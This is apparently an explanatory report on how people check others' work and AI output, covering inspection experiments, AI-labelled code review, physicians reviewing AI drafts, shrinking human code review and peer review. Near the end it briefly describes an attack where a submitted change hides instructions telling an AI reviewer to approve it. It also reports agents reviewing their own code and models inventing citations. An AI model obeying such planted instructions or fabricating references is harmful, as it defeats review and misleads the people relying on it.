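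The final analysis included 60 participants in the blinded experiment and 57 in the nonblinded one. Each person worked alone, as either a first or second inspector. In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors saw marks around targets that their partner had supposedly found. In fact, a script marked every target in the first 240 images and none in the last 80, which left nine unmarked targets for the second inspector to find. The table gives the averages for the pair's combined results.

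| Experiment and measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: image area searched | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Blinded: targets found, out of nine | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Nonblinded: image area searched | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Nonblinded: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Nonblinded: targets found in the last 80 images, out of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
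| Nonblinded: false alarms per session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

People working in pairs did not loaf in the blinded experiment. Pairs found 71% of the targets, while lone inspectors found 40%. Partial eta-squared, which measures how much of the variation in results is associated with the difference between groups, was 0.57, and 0.14 already counts as large. If two people each found 40% of the targets and their misses were independent, they would find about 64% together, slightly less than the pairs found.

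In the nonblinded experiment, second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors. The effect was large by the same convention (partial eta-squared was 0.16 across the three groups). However, second inspectors did not spend significantly less time than people working alone. Part of the gap arose because first inspectors spent longer than lone ones, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. They may have taken longer because they knew that a colleague would see their marks. Pairs still found more of the nine unmarked targets than lone inspectors did (67% against 36%, with a partial eta-squared of 0.33).

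Second inspectors who saw marks also raised very few false alarms. In an office, a reviewer raises a false alarm by questioning a correct claim, which makes the author check it again. A second reviewer who hesitates to add objections saves the author that work, but may also keep quiet about a real error.

The inspectors' computers were not connected, and Cymek paired the results of first and second inspectors only afterwards, in the analysis. The second inspectors saw no marks in the last 80 images, and the area they searched held steady or rose slightly, probably because they noticed that their partner had started to miss things. Their results therefore show how people search once a reliable partner has stopped marking anything. An edited draft is usually a harder case because the first reviewer has corrected one error and missed another, and the visible correction suggests that someone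 has read the whole page.

Breast screening offers some evidence from real work. According to Cymek, a Dutch study found that blinded double reading detected marginally more cancers than nonblinded reading but also produced slightly more false alarms. Among studies that compared two readers with one, some found a small gain, one found none, and in another the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found.

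Pairs may have gained more in the image searches than in the chemical plant because lone inspectors missed most of the letters, leaving many for a second person to find. Suppose that sharing the task lowers each person's detection rate by a quarter, as in Cymek's 2018 experiments, and that the partners' misses are independent. If a lone worker finds 89% of faults, each partner finds 67% and together they find 89%, so the second person adds nothing. If a lone worker finds 40%, each partner finds 30% and together they find 51%, so the second person still helps, though less than if sharing the task had not reduced effort.

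### Checking after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) replaced the first inspector with a machine. Its 42 student participants searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. Some worked alone. Others first watched an industrial robot arm appear to photograph and inspect boards, then searched images with red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first 240 images and 19 of the 24 in the last 80. The study measured how many of the other five each participant caught.

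People working alone found 4.23 of the five errors on average and missed 15%, while people following the robot found 3.30 and missed 34%. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took about the same time, and said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot kept moving the window over the boards but paid less attention to what appeared in it. Similarly, pilots sometimes look at a display without noticing that it shows the wrong setting.

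If this explanation is right, an employer can't confirm that someone has checked a document by recording how long it stayed open or how far they scrolled. The result would also look more like automation complacency than social loafing in the usual sense, since none of the measures of effort fell. But the evidence is thin, because the comparison rests on five defects per person and the difference is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

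### Rare errors and planted ones

The people who followed the robot had gone through 240 images without finding a defect that it had missed. Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of targets, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have found it in newly trained airport screeners as well as in ordinary volunteers, and have linked it to missed cancers in breast screening, where Cymek puts the rate at three to five cancers per thousand cases. At four per thousand, a radiologist who reads 50 cases a day will see about one cancer in five working days, and a quick "nothing here" will be correct for all the other cases.

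Unlike incentive collapse, the low-prevalence effect can occur even when people are trying to find errors, so a higher reward may not fix it. As an AI improves, the two can combine, so its users search less and overlook more of the errors they do come across.

Airports respond by inserting pictures of fake weapons and other threats among the X-ray scans of real bags, so that screeners see threats far more often than passengers carry them. This practice is called threat image projection. The pictures are sentinel items, but they can help even without the bonus in Yin and colleagues' scheme, because they lead screeners to expect threats more often. Cymek suggests using fake targets in other kinds of visual inspection too, and also suggests that training people on images with many targets might help them once targets become rare again.

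The experiments on second checkers may understate how hard it is to find a rare error. One image in ten contained a target in the letter searches, and about one in four contained a defect in the circuit-board experiment. Both rates are far higher than those in cancer screening. Lone inspectors found about 40% of the letters and 80% of the circuit-board defects. This difference is consistent with the low-prevalence effect, but the tasks also differed in difficulty and time pressure.

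### Reviewing code with an AI label

Reviewers of AI output often know, or suspect, that a machine produced it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested how that belief alone affects reviewers. They asked 32 software engineers from 20 organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each, presented as pull requests. The code came from open-source projects and predated ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and the researchers added faults to it. In two of the four files, a header attributed one or two passages to a fictional chatbot, CodeForgeAI, and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the header for some engineers and not for others, so the researchers could compare responses to identical code.

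An eye tracker recorded how long the engineers' gaze rested on each passage and how far it jumped between rests. Shorter jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming. The engineers spent longer on passages with the AI label, especially when the code was complex. The label added about five seconds to the roughly 15 they spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to their time on a 25-line passage. The length of the jumps did not change. Many engineers said afterwards that they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings showed only that they had looked at it for longer.

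In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they applied the same standards to all the code. The other 12 looked for different things depending on how far they trusted AI. Those with more trust expected sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those with less trust concentrated on whether the code did what it should. A game developer said strange code from a person probably has a reason behind it, since "they went through the effort of writing this". The same strangeness in AI code looked like a mistake, so the label alone was enough to remove effort as a sign of care.

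Fourteen engineers used the prompt. Some treated it as a specification and went back and forth between it and the code to check whether they matched. Others read it as documentation of the code's purpose. By passing on the prompt, a sender can therefore, with almost no effort, give the reviewer something to check the code against, though the prompt itself may be wrong.

The extra looking time may not be entirely a response to AI. The editor also highlighted the labelled passages, and the prompt gave engineers more to think about, so a highlighted note about a human author might have held their attention too. The researchers did not measure how many of the added faults the engineers found, and told them beforehand that nobody would assess their performance. Earlier research has linked looking longer at faulty code with finding more bugs, but in the circuit-board experiment people looked for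 the same time and found fewer defects.

Khojah and colleagues left automated tests out of the task. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers moved their attention from the code to the tests when a change was labeled as machine-written. This finding supports part of Romanchuk and Bondar's argument, that reviewers turn to quick signals. It also suggests that the extra time reviewers spent in Khojah and colleagues' experiment might not have gone to the code if tests had been available.

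### Physicians and drafted replies

A study in medicine tested more directly whether people catch errors in AI-written text. Some clinics use AI to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and a physician reads each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this work with primary care physicians and included drafts that contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a sample of about 20.

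The exact rate is uncertain with so few physicians, but the result would be hard to reconcile with careful checking. The participants had the expertise that a student or a patient lacks, and reading the drafts was their only safeguard against sending a mistake. Omissions are a particular problem because nothing in a fluent draft shows that a warning is missing, and a physician reading it doesn't have to think about what the patient needs to know, as they would when writing a reply from scratch.

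The miss rate does not show how much of the problem is specific to AI, because the same physicians might also miss errors in a reply drafted by a nurse. The finding would still apply to better AI models, since it concerns what readers do when a draft is wrong. If wrong drafts become rarer, the low-prevalence effect suggests that physicians will catch a smaller share of them.

Checking drafts properly also takes some of the time they are supposed to save. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care portal conversations, which found that AI drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to physicians' editing. The analysis did not test whether physicians caught planted errors. Together with the simulation, though, it suggests that a clinic should not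 count a fast approval as time saved without knowing whether the physician read the draft properly.

### Study material that a tutor had checked

Dang and Nguyen also examined whether students in the economics course benefited from the AI material that the teaching assistant had checked. They compared exam marks for two cohorts of 85 students. Each half of the course was worth 50 marks in the same exam. Only the second half had the checked material, and only in the second year.

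From one year to the next, average marks rose by 0.73 in the half with the material, which could be chance, and fell by 1.61 in the other half, a difference of 2.34 marks. Most of this advantage came from weaker students. The number of students who scored below 30, the boundary for an upper-second-class mark, fell from 20 to 9 in the half with the material and rose from 6 to 16 in the other half. If the five lowest-scoring students from the earlier year are left out, the average advantage is no longer statistically significant, but the change in how many students scored below 30 remains.

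This pattern fits Dang and Nguyen's view that checking is hardest for the students who know least, but the course did not test that view, because no students received the same material unchecked for comparison. Weaker students may have benefited just from having podcasts and practice questions, and some students may have moved revision time from one half of the course to the other.

The researchers also gathered comments from 36 students, which show how people at the end of a chain respond when they learn that someone has already checked the material. One said she had been half-listening for mistakes until she learned that the assistant had checked the podcast, and then "relaxed and actually learned". Another said he no longer asked whether the material was right, which let him ask deeper questions about it. Several trusted the assistant because they knew her from tutorials, and said they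 would not have trusted the AI.

A competent check is meant to let students be less vigilant. The assistant estimated that she spent about two and a half hours on five weeks of material, or less than two minutes per student, and 85 students checking it separately would have needed far more time in total. But less vigilant students would also be less likely to notice an error she had missed. Dang and Nguyen warn that the label could keep its effect even if the checking became hasty, for example because a department produced more material without giving the assistant more time. They recommend recording what someone checked and when.

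### Why some people look harder and others ease off

The engineers spent extra time on code with an AI label, while people who followed the robot found fewer defects and most physicians let faulty drafts through. These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the engineers' experiment measured how long they looked at the code, and the other two measured whether people caught the errors. The engineers might have missed just as many faults in the labelled code as in the rest.

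The checkers also had different reasons to trust what they were checking. The engineers had never used CodeForgeAI and many of them mistrusted AI code in general, whereas the robot had marked 72 defects correctly before it missed one. Experience of a partner's work seems to affect trust more than reputation does. In a study of materials testing that Cymek describes, only some of the second inspectors learned in advance that their colleague was highly experienced. The colleague found only 66% of the flaws, and the two groups of second inspectors did equally well. If people respond to AI in the same way, the extra attention that a label attracts should fade as the tool proves right. The engineers reviewed four files in an hour-long session, which was too short to test this.

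Other work also competes for a checker's attention. Second checkers cut their effort sharply in the chemical plant experiment, where they had two other tasks. In the image search experiment they had no other tasks, and their effort was not significantly lower than that of people working alone. Cymek thinks the extra workload may explain the difference, though the experiments differed in other ways too. Most people who review a colleague's draft have their own work to do, so the chemical plant experiment is probably the better guide to an office.

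The laboratory sessions lasted about 50 to 90 minutes, a missed target harmed nobody, and none of the image inspectors had a backlog that grew while they searched. The partners were strangers or did not exist. Colleagues who work together for years learn whose drafts need close reading, but they may also be reluctant to correct someone senior. Interview studies of nurses and other hospital staff who double-check medicines have found that people defer to authority and skip checks when they are short of time.

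People in an experiment also tend to stay careful because they know they are being studied. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the circuit-board researchers expect motivation to drop much more in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and they want to test skilled workers in real workplaces.

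## What code review records show

Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, software teams have backlogs and colleagues waiting for answers. Many teams store and review code on platforms such as GitHub, which log who proposed each change, who commented on it, who approved it and when. These records cover years of ordinary work and show how much reviewing people did as the work piled up, though not whether someone who approved a change had read it.

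### One company's push to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company would measure progress in merged pull requests per engineer per month. It paid for AI coding tools without capping their use, and later gave outside researchers access to its records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

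The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimated how much of this increase came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool. Developers started at different times and some never did, so the researchers could account for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026, though some of their other methods give lower estimates. Developers also chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so part of the gain may reflect their enthusiasm rather than the effect of AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that engineers weren't meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

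The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company handled the extra load mainly with software. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, in which a human wrote a comment, fell from about 39% to 21%.

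The evidence on what caused this shift is weaker than the evidence on output. Automated review reached all the developers at about the same time, so no group kept the old system for comparison. The AI tools, the target and the new review software may all have contributed. He and colleagues describe the trend without estimating what caused it, but they did find that after developers adopted AI, the silent approvals they gave rose faster than their commented reviews.

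### What the percentages hide

A count can rise even as its share of the total falls, if the total is growing. The table converts the percentages into counts for every 100 pull requests the company handled before the surge.

| Most that any human did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

On these figures, substantive reviews rose by two thirds, while changes without a substantive review rose fourfold, from 61 to 245. Changes that no human reviewed rose ninefold.

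The calculation assumes that the starting percentages and the starting volume come from the same months. He and colleagues measure volume against January to April 2025 but do not say which month the 39% comes from. They also report that the substantive share of merged pull requests peaked near 48% before the target. If the calculation starts from 48%, substantive reviews rose by only about a third, and changes without a substantive review rose almost fivefold.

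The records of individual reviewers offer a rough check. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, and there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, which implies about 1.5 times as many commented reviews in total, between the two estimates. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, which implies about three times as many in total, as in the table.

Each reviewer kept doing about as much careful review as before and approved most of the extra work without comment. This looks like the fixed supply of reviewing hours in Ma's inequality, although comments are only a crude measure of care.

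Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review took at least 63 hours from first saved change to final decision. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same threshold peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped substantive review.

### Why reverts did not rise

After the company cut back sharply on human review, the rate of reverts, in which developers undo a change they have already merged, stayed about flat. Reverts are one sign of trouble, and the company should have had more trouble if human review had been catching serious errors.

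He and colleagues also checked whether the author of a merged change opened a bug fix in the same part of the codebase within a week. This was 5.3 percentage points more likely when the change carried the company's AI label. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which a faulty change would not explain. Authors who used AI seem to have been busier in general, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

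Results were similar in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared projects before and after they adopted AI and found no meaningful change in the number of reports labelled as bugs. Bug fixes became a larger share of commits (saved changes to the code), but mainly because the total number of commits fell.

One possible explanation is that much of the human review was unnecessary. Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* summarises earlier studies at Microsoft in which reviewers' comments mostly concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. One of those studies concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. If that is generally true, a team that reviews less will lose shared knowledge and consistency, neither of which causes a revert.

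Another possibility is that the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught. They looked at 84% of pull requests by the end of the study period, but it is uncertain how good they were. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on past changes that contained confirmed bugs. On open-source code, a reviewer running Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs. That model came out in February 2026, near the end of the period that He and colleagues studied, so earlier reviewers were probably worse.

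Damage may also have occurred that these measures missed. Developers revert a change only if they notice the fault and find it easier to undo the change than to repair it. Some faults stay hidden for years, as did Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered the widely used OpenSSL software in 2011 and exposed passwords and card details before anyone reported it. The follow-up test covers only fixes by the same author within two weeks. Authors also open a bug fix within a week of 45.5% of changes anyway, so a modest increase in real repairs would be hard to see.

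From the company's records, He et al. estimate that by April 2026, AI had raised bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. This gives some reason for concern, but they had no access to the company's bug reports, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or repairing new AI code. AI tools also write more uniform pull request titles, which makes fixes easier to count.

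If a company merges three times as many changes at the same revert rate, it also reverts three times as many. But changes with the AI label were larger, so the same revert rate per change means fewer reverts per line of code.

The company could test these explanations by randomly assigning routine changes to human and automated review, automated review alone, or neither, then tracing bugs found over the next year or two to the changes that introduced them. If routine changes don't need review, all three groups will have about the same rate of bugs. If the software now does what human reviewers did, only the unreviewed group will have a higher rate. If human review prevents slow damage, the group with human reviewers will have a lower rate than the other two, but the difference may take months to appear. Random assignment matters because developers presumably ask colleagues to review the changes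 that worry them most, which makes human review look less effective than it is. Sentinel items would show sooner what reviewers catch.

### The case for ending human code review

Monperrus argues that organisations should stop requiring people to review routine code changes. Review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large companies and can delay a change for days. He thinks AI agents can already serve every purpose of review, including spreading knowledge, since an agent can explain unfamiliar code on request. He particularly criticises the arrangement most organisations adopt first, in which an AI writes code and a person must approve it. He argues that people struggle to find subtle errors when reading a plausible change on a screen, and that as volume grows they approve whatever passes the tests, so their review takes time but protects nobody.

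At least one company, StrongDM, has gone further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team there that builds software under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The engineers write specifications and test scenarios, and agents keep working on the code until it passes. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* notes that StrongDM makes security software, including tools that control who can access a company's systems. McCarthy's account comes from the company itself and shows only that the method is possible.

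The records from He and colleagues support Monperrus's diagnosis, since most of the additional human reviews were silent approvals. But they don't show that human review is worthless. Reviewers who approve without comment may have nothing to add, or they may have too little time, in which case a company could also send them fewer changes. Monperrus's argument depends on how well agents review code compared with humans, but he acknowledges that nobody has properly tested this on a controlled set of known defects.

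Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from a large company, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Each AI reviewer could explore the code as it stood at the time but was not told that a bug existed. A bug counted as found if one of the reviewer's five most serious findings described it. The best reviewer, which ran Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source changes.

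That average combines two groups of bugs. The AI found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, so a project that replaced its human reviewers with the AI would have let about a fifth of those through. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that got past whatever review the project did and came to light only after merging, so a project that added the AI to its human reviewers could have caught many errors that they missed. The test can't show which kind of reviewer is better overall, because people had by definition caught every bug in the first group and missed every bug in the second, and it doesn't count false alarms.

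The best score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in about five months, so arguments based on the bugs AI still misses may not hold for long. Missing context is a more durable problem. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on the company's private code, partly because more of its bugs could not be recognised from the changed lines alone. Monperrus would keep human review for major design decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. If private code often depends on such requirements, that last category could cover much of what companies write.

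Two AI reviewers may also share the same blind spots. Monperrus recommends using different models to write and review code, but open-source practice differed, at least until late 2025. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), Zhong, Noei and colleagues found 928 review conversations in which an AI agent commented on agent-written code. In 94% of them, the agent was reviewing its own work.

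AI reviewers are also open to an attack that does not work on people, in which someone submits a change containing hidden instructions to approve it. Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists.

The dispute is partly about blame. Monperrus replies that companies already let automated tests block or release software without naming a person responsible for each result, and that they can govern AI review the same way. This is essentially the last of Romanchuk and Bondar's options, in which the organisation lets the system decide and accepts liability. It works if the organisation can pay for the harm, but a customer whose data leaks through an unread change may value the promised compensation less than a check of that change.

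### AI comments also need checking

An AI reviewer does part of the search for errors, but someone then has to decide whether its comments are right. At the company that He and colleagues studied, software wrote about half of all comments on pull requests.

Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. AI agents started more than half of these conversations. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that agents made and 56.5% of those that people made. At those rates, developers consider about six AI suggestions for each one they adopt, compared with fewer than two human suggestions. Code also grew more in length and complexity after developers adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones.

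Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that agents started ended after the first comment. The developer may have fixed the problem without replying, decided the comment was wrong, or never read it, and we can't tell which from the lack of a reply.

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied comments by three AI tools in 341 open-source Python projects and counted about 71% of them as acted on. This does not necessarily contradict Zhong and colleagues, who counted a suggestion as adopted only if it ended up in the code. Cynthia and colleagues mostly relied on whether someone had marked the conversation as resolved, which a developer can do with one click after dismissing a comment. The 71% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many comments were useful. The period it covers is also unclear, because the stated cut-off date for pull requests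 is a year before the newest tool they set out to study appeared.

Only about 7% of unresolved comments had received a reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions and found two especially common reasons for leaving a comment unresolved: the AI was wrong, or it objected to something the developers had done on purpose. In the second case, the developer has to explain a design decision to a tool that may raise the same objection again. People were most likely to act on comments that included a specific code change, and less likely to act on long or complicated ones. This suggests that a reviewer, human or machine, can save the recipient effort by proposing a fix, though the recipient can also more easily accept one without thinking.

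AI comments can also change where human reviewers look. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. They also cite a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, where developers acted on many AI comments but pull requests took longer to close on average.

### Who does the extra reviewing in open source

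Open-source projects often rely on a few experienced developers, called core contributors, to review what everyone else submits. Many are volunteers, and nobody can order them to review more. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to core contributors after GitHub released an early version of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021. Copilot officially supported only five programming languages at first, so Xu and colleagues compared Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with projects in others, from a year before the release to a year after.

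The projects in supported languages received 4.3% more pull requests, and authors had to revise each one about 2.4% more after submitting it. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. The core contributors, defined as the most active quarter, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. AI seems to have helped occasional contributors write more code, which experienced ones then had to check.

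The evidence for the last step is thin. In the researchers' main comparison of core and other contributors, the difference in reviewing is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than most researchers accept. Xu and colleagues also estimate that a core contributor reviewed only about 10 more pull requests a year, on top of 166, but made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews would be unlikely to take as much time as 164 commits unless they were exceptionally demanding, so something else probably explains much of the drop in commits. The researchers also could not see who used Copilot, and during most of this period access was limited mainly to Microsoft and GitHub employees and selected volunteers.

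Early Copilot only suggested code as a developer typed. Today's agents write whole pull requests, so much more work may now reach core contributors, but this study cannot measure it. Later evidence suggests that these developers also handle much of AI reviewers' output. Cynthia and colleagues found that core developers, whom they define as the most experienced fifth in each project, resolved most of the AI comments on their own pull requests, especially those about design. Less experienced developers had a larger role in resolving comments about functional bugs. A typical project in their data had only three core developers.

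Xu and colleagues measured this burden by counting reviews, without accounting for how long each one took. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. If that holds more widely, reviewers' work grows faster than the number of pull requests, though AI-written changes may just be larger or harder.

### Writing more code than reaches users

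When reviewers cannot keep up, work may wait for review instead of being approved unread. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for signs of such delays among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI now may use it privately.

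The increases shrink at each step from writing code to releasing it. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits and opened about 150% more pull requests. They worked on 50% more projects, and the number of releases (packaged versions ready for people to use) rose by 30%.

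Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and a value well below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other. A simplified version of their model with a single stage shows what that implies. If *X* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort that goes into turning it into a product, both starting at 1 and equally important, output is

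(0.5 × *X*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling *X* while *H* stays at 1 raises output by 21%, and making *X* infinite raises it by only 26%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first doubling. Much further improvement requires more human effort or a way to do without it.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests per engineer more than doubled, while the share of pull requests that received a substantive review fell by almost half. The two studies are compatible, because a team that insists on careful review may see much of its extra code wait in a queue, while a team that relaxes the requirement can merge the code but takes on a risk that is hard to measure. The comparison is loose because merging a change comes before releasing a product, and He and colleagues did not count releases.

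There may also be bottlenecks other than review. Demirer and colleagues did not measure reviewers' time. People may use AI to start projects they don't intend to release, and teams may put more changes into each release. In app stores, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

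These results are a reason to distrust productivity figures from companies that sell AI coding tools, because those figures often count activity near the start of the process. GitHub, for example, reported nearly a billion commits in 2025. A commit count does not show whether anyone reviewed or used the code, and among the developers in Demirer and colleagues' study, commits grew six times as much as releases did. Demirer and colleagues also used data from a vendor, Microsoft, but mainly to establish when developers had started using each tool, and they took their output measures from public records.

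## What peer review records show

A scientific conference has a fixed date, so its organisers have to decide on every paper within a few months, however many arrive, whereas a software team that falls behind on reviews can let changes wait. In machine learning, where conferences matter as much as journals, submissions have grown so fast that organisers now publish accounts of how they coped.

Authors gain most from the process, since accepted papers help them get jobs and funding. Unpaid reviewers do most of the checking, usually three or four to a paper. An area chair, also unpaid, then reads their reports, leads the discussion and recommends a decision, and senior chairs settle difficult cases. Kim, Deng and colleagues report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) that 76,159 authors submitted papers to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and 17,886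 people reviewed them. If all the authors had shared the reviewing equally, each would have written about one review. But many authors are students without the expertise to review, so the reviewers had to write four or five each.

### Submissions and reviewers

ICML's two main rivals are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and a similar retrospective by ICLR give comparable figures.

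| Conference | Submissions | Reviewers | Submissions per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 20,518 | 1.05 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 18,054 | 1.08 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1.38 |

An area chair handled about 13 papers at NeurIPS and 14 at ICML. The number of papers has continued to grow. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 main-track papers at this year's conference, about 50% more than the 5,290 NeurIPS accepted in 2025.

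The NeurIPS chairs write that they had to appoint more first-time area chairs in 2025, and that even experienced reviewers struggled with topics so new that few experts exist. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end long exchanges with authors, then staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair, who has to work out what the reviewer really thinks.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

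There is no good causal estimate of how much AI has contributed to the growth in submissions. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and 3.8 times as many in 2026. Over the same period, submissions to CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, rose by a factor of 2.1. Authors in both fields can use the same writing tools. If the tools had the same effect in both, they could at most have roughly doubled ICML's submissions, and the rest of the growth must have other causes, such as more people and money entering machine learning. But the comparison is rough, because machine-learning researchers may use AI more, and AI also speeds up the programming their papers depend on.

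Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned the ICLR 2026 submissions for AI-written text. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that in 9% of them, more than half the text was AI-generated. Without those papers, ICLR would still have had nearly 17,800 submissions. This doesn't show how many submissions were due to AI, since some of those authors would have submitted anyway, and AI can help someone finish a paper sooner without writing any of it. Authors also resubmit rejected papers to the next conference, so the same paper can appear in more than one conference's total.

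AI has probably added to the growth, but papers that AI mostly wrote were still a small minority in late 2025.

### What reviewers missed before AI

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) sent 420 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ a manuscript with eight planted weaknesses. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. Reviewers who had to sign their reports did no better than those who stayed anonymous, which suggests that naming a checker does little unless somebody later finds out what the checker missed.

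In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and no more than about three in the others. Training made little difference.

At that rate, a single reviewer catches about 29% of major errors. Three reviewers would together catch 64% if they missed errors independently. The papers were medical, and machine learning may differ, but the one comparable result from a large machine-learning conference is worse. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment there in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw.

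Reviewers also disagreed about which papers deserved acceptance. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Roughly a quarter of papers were accepted, so if the committees had chosen at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the papers the other accepted. The committees therefore shared some standards, but whether a borderline paper was accepted depended heavily on who read it.

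### References to papers that do not exist

AI has made fabricated references much more common, because language models sometimes invent them, with plausible titles and well-known authors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1%, contained fabricated citations. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched all papers from three major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference, half of them at the most recent conference.

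*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, used a stricter method. People checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers. One had a real title and the right venue, but none of the listed authors had written the paper. At the largest conference in the study, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The researchers could verify none from earlier years.

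These figures are confirmed minimums, because they include only fabricated references that someone has tried to find. An invented reference shows that no author or reviewer acted on a fault that an internet search would have exposed, though it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong.

Reviewers have an excuse for not looking up every reference. If 1% of papers contain an invented reference, a reviewer who reads four papers for each conference will see one about once in 25 conferences, so checking them all would almost always be wasted effort. An author can check the list once, with far less trouble, and knows which references came from an AI.

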